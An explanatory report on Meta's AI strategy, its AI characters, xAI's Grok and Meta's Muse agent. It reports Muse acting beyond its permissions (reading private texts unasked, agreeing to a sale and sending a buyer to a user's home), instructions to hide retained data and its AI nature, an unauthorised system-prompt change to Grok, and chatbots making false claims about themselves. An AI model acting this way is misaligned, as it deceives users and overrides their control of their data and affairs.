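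Microsoft, Google and Amazon are building on a similar scale, but they also rent computing power to other companies. If their own AI products disappoint, they can rent the machines to customers and recover part of the cost. Meta sells little computing power, so it has to earn the money back through its apps, either by showing more advertisements and charging more for each, or by finding something new to sell.

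Goldman argued in August 2025 that the purpose of superintelligence at Meta was to increase engagement and advertising revenue. AI that recommends better posts keeps people scrolling, and AI that matches advertisements to users more accurately makes each advertisement worth more to the advertiser. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group liked Meta's prospects because its revenue depended less on research breakthroughs than on using AI to attract more daily users. Mike Proulx of Forrester thought instead that Meta wanted to build "the best and most powerful AI models, period", and noted that Zuckerberg had called AI glasses the main way superintelligence would enter people's lives.

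The difference matters because better advertising doesn't require the most powerful model in the world. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 and the equipment lasts five years on average, the purchases would add about $28 billion to its annual costs, before electricity and staff. At the third quarter's rate Meta takes in roughly $258 billion a year, so it would need about 11 per cent more revenue to cover that one year's purchases. Revenue grew 26 per cent year on year, which is comfortably enough for now. But each year's purchases add further costs, and MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States, an average of $200 billion a year.

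Investors were already uneasy about the spending in October 2025, when Meta announced billions more for that year and the next. Its shares fell 11 per cent, wiping out more than $200 billion of market value, according to Landymore. The spending may not explain the whole fall, because Meta also reported net income of only $2.7 billion for the quarter. A year later, the shares rose more than 5 per cent in the hours after the third-quarter results but were down 3 per cent by the next morning. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the fall to the same spending forecast, although the forecast had not changed overnight. A judge had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case hours before the results, so it would be rash to explain either movement by AI alone.

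Shareholders who dislike the plan can sell their shares but cannot vote it down. Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast that in late 2025 he had talked about writing a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion" and asked Wang whether he was sure it would work.

Meta has staked more on Muse than on any other new product. Muse is an AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks for its user. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and reached 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Witman. That is a good start for an app, but investors can infer almost nothing about revenue from it because the app is free.

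### Who remained in late 2026

Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer on 23 November 2026, when The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reported his call for the industry to rethink how it develops advanced AI. In an interview that October, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), he spoke of Friedman as a close colleague. By then, more than 200 researchers reported directly to Wang.

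Andrew Tulloch, whom Meta had hired from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and who was famous for his pay, was leaving by September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person briefed on the matter, who said Tulloch had put off leaving until Muse launched. His reason for leaving is unclear. If he did wait, his exit was much less damaging to Meta than Knight's, since he stayed to finish the work.

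There is no reliable count of how many of the 11 researchers in Zuckerberg's memo stayed. In August 2026 Axios wrote that several of Meta's prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI, but it gave no number and did not mention Zhao. Meta was still hiring to replace the people it had lost. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Meta recruited Metz that same month, after he had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab earlier in the year.

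Meta has also had trouble keeping people who work on security. In June 2026 it hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that protects AI systems from attack, and members of their team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that they would strengthen Meta's security work on AI agents. Meta had parted with them by 2 October, less than four weeks after Muse brought such an agent to the public's phones. A spokesperson told Gold (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned".

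## AI characters, chatbots and false content at Meta, xAI and OpenAI

At the end of December 2024, Murphy and Cristina Criddle published an interview with Connor Hayes, Meta's vice-president of product for generative AI, about AI characters. These are chatbots with a name, a personality and sometimes their own social media profile. Hayes said the characters would have bios and profile pictures and would make and share their own posts. He expected them to "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do". Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2025) quoted that remark and credited both reporters.

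Pixel Envy's *Meta Envisages Social Media Filled With A.I.-Generated Users* reports that Meta expected AI characters to fill its platforms "in the next few years" and help engage its 3 billion users. The post describes a hypothetical feed of machine-made "slop", suggested posts and advertisements, with just enough from friends to keep people opening the app. Hayes was speaking on the record about his own product, so there was little doubt that Meta had this plan. Much of the trouble that followed came from people who thought Meta had already launched the characters.

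### Old profiles mistaken for new ones

Within days, people found Instagram and Facebook accounts that fitted Hayes's description. The most notorious was Liv, whose bio read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". In *‘This Is Weird’*, James (2025) reported complaints ranging from "this is weird" to "this is very offensive".

These accounts were well over a year old. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* explained that almost all users had ignored them and that none had posted since April 2024. Meta had already deleted many of them, but the rest could still chat, so anyone who found one in January 2025 got a reply and could reasonably assume the account was new. Hayes had been talking about tools that would let users create characters to exist alongside ordinary profiles, not about these older accounts.

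After the article appeared, Meta spokesperson Liz Sweeney told 404 Media that "there is confusion" between the interview and the old accounts, and that Meta was now deleting them. She told CNN that Hayes had been describing a long-term "vision for AI characters" and had not announced a product. That was fair, since the FT had described the change as years away, though some retellings had not. For example, Ma (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, that Hayes had said Meta "is rolling out" such products.

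Sweeney also said that a bug had stopped people from blocking the accounts and that Meta was removing them to fix it. A real bug could easily have gone unnoticed until the accounts went viral, because few people would have tried to block accounts that had been silent for nine months. But the obvious fix was to repair the blocking feature, and deleting the accounts also spared Meta further embarrassment.

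### Chatbots as witnesses

Journalists interviewed the chatbots before the accounts disappeared. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about its creators, it replied that they were "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male". It later said that its existence "currently perpetuates harm". Allison Morrow of CNN questioned "Grandpa Brian", which claimed to be a retired African American entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. It eventually compared its grandfatherly love to "cult leaders' tactics" and said that Meta had put "emotional manipulation" ahead of the truth.

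None of this is good evidence about Meta. A language model writes whatever plausibly continues the conversation, and it has no information about who built it unless its developers supplied it. Liv changed its claimed ancestry to suit the user, telling a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American, so it is a poor source on who was on the engineering team. Morrow asked Meta whether Brian's story was credible and got no answer.

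Meta probably did want more engagement, as Brian said, but the reason to believe it is that the FT had just reported it. The transcripts do show how the bots behaved. Meta had released characters with invented racial identities to the public, and at least one of them claimed at first to be partly based on a real man.

### An AI version of Zuckerberg

In April 2026 the FT reported that Meta was building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to talk to employees. The Irish Times ran the story without a byline, but Daring Fireball's *FT* (2026) quoted it under Murphy's name and compared the project to a dystopian film about an evil corporation.

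Murphy gave the number of sources for most of her claims, which lets readers see how much support each one had:

| Claim | People cited |
|---|---|
| Meta was developing photorealistic 3D characters that users could talk to in real time | four |
| It had recently begun to prioritise a Zuckerberg character | three |
| Zuckerberg was helping to train and test the character, which could talk to employees and give them feedback | one |
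| The character was learning from his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy | the same person |
| Influencers and creators might one day get similar characters | one |
| Zuckerberg had spent five to 10 hours a week coding on AI projects and sitting in on technical reviews | one |

The idea in the headline, an artificial Zuckerberg for the staff, therefore had the weakest support. One well-placed source can be enough, and this one knew a lot of detail, but the project was at an early stage, when even insiders may disagree about its purpose. The Irish Times version includes no comment from Meta on the character.

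Other outlets made the evidence look stronger than it was. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) attributed the report of the staff-facing character to all four people. It also put quotation marks around Murphy's paraphrase about employees feeling "more connected to the founder", as if a source had used those words.

Particle.news' *Meta Is Reportedly Building a Photorealistic Mark Zuckerberg AI for Internal Use* wrongly said that Zuckerberg spent five to ten hours each week "training and testing AI characters". He spent those hours on code and technical reviews. Fox News' *Meta reportedly building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* partly made the same mistake by describing him as "increasingly hands-on" with training the characters, but it correctly said that the hours went on different AI projects. The Next Web reported the hours correctly. The mistake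 is easy to make when shortening the story, because Murphy mentioned Zuckerberg's work on his character in one paragraph and his weekly hours a few paragraphs later.

The error changes the picture of how Zuckerberg runs Meta, because spending up to 10 hours a week on his own digital double would make him look vain. If he spends that time writing code and sitting in on reviews, he is supervising his engineers closely, which fits Alexandr Wang's reported complaint about micromanagement four months earlier.

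The same story reported that Meta had invited product managers to take a "skills baseline exercise", which included a system design test and some "vibe coding", or writing software by telling an AI what to do. Some feared that the exercise would lead to job cuts. Meta said it was optional and meant to show where people needed training. Staff with such worries might be careful about what they said to an AI that stood in for their boss. The story does not say whether Meta would keep records of the conversations.

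### Sexualised characters and teenage users

Murphy's story also traced the characters' history. Meta launched its first ones in September 2023, some based on celebrities such as Snoop Dogg. Several people told her that Meta developed them as Zuckerberg noted the success, "particularly with younger users", of Character AI, a start-up offering companion chatbots. Meta dropped the celebrity versions in the summer of 2024 because few people used them, according to The Next Web. It then let users make their own characters through a tool called AI Studio. Reports emerged in 2025 that users were generating overtly sexual characters, when the public and regulators were already concerned about child safety.

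That account puts most of the blame on users. Fox News also reported that internal documents that came to light in 2025 showed Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had allowed chatbots to have inappropriate interactions with children. This is worse for Meta because it cannot blame users for doing what its own rules permit.

In October 2025, Meta announced new parental controls that would let parents block particular AI characters or turn off their children's private chats with them. Three months later, it said teenagers would lose access to AI characters across its apps. Character AI's popularity with teenagers had helped interest Zuckerberg in the format. The ban is a much simpler safeguard than parental controls because it doesn't rely on parents to find a setting. But it works only if Meta knows which users are teenagers, and some lie about their age.

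### Grok's answers about South Africa

In May 2025 Murphy and Criddle reported that the chatbot Grok was answering X users' questions on all sorts of subjects with remarks about race relations in South Africa. Grok brought up "white genocide", a false conspiracy theory that there is an organised effort to exterminate the country's white population. One reader, whose post Murphy shared, had at first assumed that the users must have asked about race.

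xAI soon said on X that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every user's question. A new line in the prompt takes effect immediately and in every conversation, with no need to retrain the model. This fits what users saw, a sudden fixation that turned up in unrelated answers. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

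xAI convincingly explained how it happened but did not name the person responsible. That matters more than it would at most companies because Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often said in public that white people there faced persecution. It was natural to wonder whether somebody had made the change to please him, and nothing xAI published settles that. The episode shows that one person inside an AI company could change what its chatbot told a very large audience. The company's checks did not prevent it, and security against outside hackers would not have helped.

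Six months earlier, Ma noted, a Grok reply to a user had called Musk himself "one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X". Grok has no settled view of Musk. Its answers depend on its training, its prompt and the material it retrieves from X, so the difference between this answer and the later ones doesn't show that it rebelled and then obeyed.

On 2 June 2025, less than three weeks after the Grok story, Murphy posted the FT's scoop on xAI's $300 million share sale, which she said validated the $113 billion price set when the company bought X. Musk had controlled both companies in that deal, so a price that outside investors would pay was better evidence of xAI's value. But the shares on offer came to less than 0.3 per cent of the company, and a few enthusiastic buyers can support almost any valuation when so little is for sale. A post that Murphy shared compared xAI's valuation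 with $61 billion for Anthropic, whose models were at least as well regarded.

### Fact-checking, faked voices and OpenAI

Murphy has written more about the people who check for false content than about AI-made fakes. In late 2024 she reported on Donald Trump's promise to crack down on universities that study misinformation, which he called part of a "censorship cartel". The threats included legal action and funding cuts, and one professor told Murphy about being badly frightened. Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to run the US communications regulator, reposted the story with the caption "Buh-bye". If universities stop this research, the public will have to rely more on what the platforms choose to disclose about themselves.

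Meta was retreating from moderation at the same time. It conceded that it "overdid it" with some of its past moderation, which Murphy called an apparent overture to Trump. In January 2025 she listed what Zuckerberg had done in eight days, including loosening the rules on hate speech and ending third-party fact-checking, in which outside organisations rated posts for accuracy. Meta dropped the fact-checkers within weeks of Hayes's interview, so it was planning for many more machine-made posts while removing people who might have checked them. The two decisions may have been unrelated, and fact-checkers would not have seen private chats with a bot in any case.

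The FT has reported on AI-made disinformation, but none of that work can be confirmed as Murphy's. Around the time OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora, a Nieman Lab article cited an FT report on the use of voice-cloning tools against elections. The article also quoted an expert, Anlen, who said faked audio is harder to spot than faked video because a listener often has to know how the person talks, and background noise or other voices can hide the flaws.

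OpenAI hardly features in Murphy's confirmed work. The main exception is the April 2025 story on advertising agencies and chatbots, which covered ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Chatbots learn from text on the web and often search it before answering, so an agency can try to influence them by changing what they are likely to read. Unlike the advertisements in Google's search results, a recommendation that an agency has engineered carries no label and looks like the chatbot's own judgment, even if it is accurate.

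Otherwise, her reporting on OpenAI is mostly about the researchers it lost to Meta, some of whom it rehired. She has written little or nothing about OpenAI's safety work or about safety testing at other laboratories.

### The Muse agent

On 5 May 2026 the FT reported that Meta was building a highly personalised assistant to carry out everyday tasks for its users. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans Advanced ‘Agentic’ AI Assistant for Consumers* (2026) repeated the report without naming a reporter. One person told the FT that some Meta staff were testing the assistant. Another said Meta wanted it to be similar to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. Four months later Meta launched Muse, which closely matched that description. Muse can order groceries or call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

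Muse is also the closest thing Meta has released to the characters Hayes had in mind, though people use it through its own app rather than in their Facebook or Instagram feeds. It has a cartoon face, and its internal instructions include the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." But an agent needs much more access than a character does, and it can do harm without saying anything false.

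Wright (2026) collected Muse's early failures in *Meta Goes All-In On AI for Businesses Before Muse Goes Horribly Wrong*. Muse analysed at least one user's private texts without being asked. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, said it agreed to sell something of his at a low price and sent the buyer to his house without telling him. Muse is supposed to ask permission before it completes a sale. Meta also had to patch a flaw that let attackers divert a user's dictated audio, and a token that gave access to the user's Muse account, to their own server.

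These are individual cases, and a product with millions of downloads will have some. The security flaw is the most serious, because an attacker could have used it against people who had done nothing unusual. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop. In a survey of 1,500 American consumers by the investment firm Oppenheimer, only 8 per cent said they would trust Meta with their passwords, compared with 30 per cent for Google.

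The most detailed criticism concerns what Muse records. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's instructions and found that every hour it updates files on its user and on the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The files cover how people met, what they disagree about and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Muse also tries to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to learn which of its prompts work best. One example in the instructions was a user who responded better to short nudges after 10pm.

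This is much better evidence than Liv's confessions because Time read the instructions that Meta had written, Muse users can check the same files, and Meta did not dispute the findings. The instructions show what Meta wanted the agent to do, but they don't prove that Muse always follows them. The late-night nudge was an example, not a record of a real person.

Meta responded that Muse remembers what matters to its users so that it can help them, and that users decide how much access it gets. It said it does not share the data with its advertising system, and that agents remove names and other identifying details before passing on lessons to improve the product. Meta also planned to offer encryption that would prevent even the company from reading the data, but this was not available when Time published its findings in October.

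Some of this is reasonable, since an assistant needs to remember details such as who a user's sister is. The instructions on forgetting are harder to defend. If a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to say so. It is also instructed never to call itself "AI" in voice mode. Both instructions hide information that users need to decide how far to trust Muse.

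In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the American privacy group EPIC objected to the word "agent" because people may take it to mean that the software has a duty to act in their interest, as a lawyer or an estate agent does for a client. The article is criticism, not a formal legal complaint.

Meta launched Muse in Britain in November. The *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) from the ICO, the country's privacy regulator, says it told Meta before the launch that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Including the wider public matters because Muse keeps files on people who have never installed it, and Meta's assurance that "each person stays in control of their Muse" doesn't help them.

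Meta has agreed to report to the ICO under a voluntary scheme as the product develops. The regulator has not said whether Muse complies with the law, only that Meta is responsible for making sure it does.
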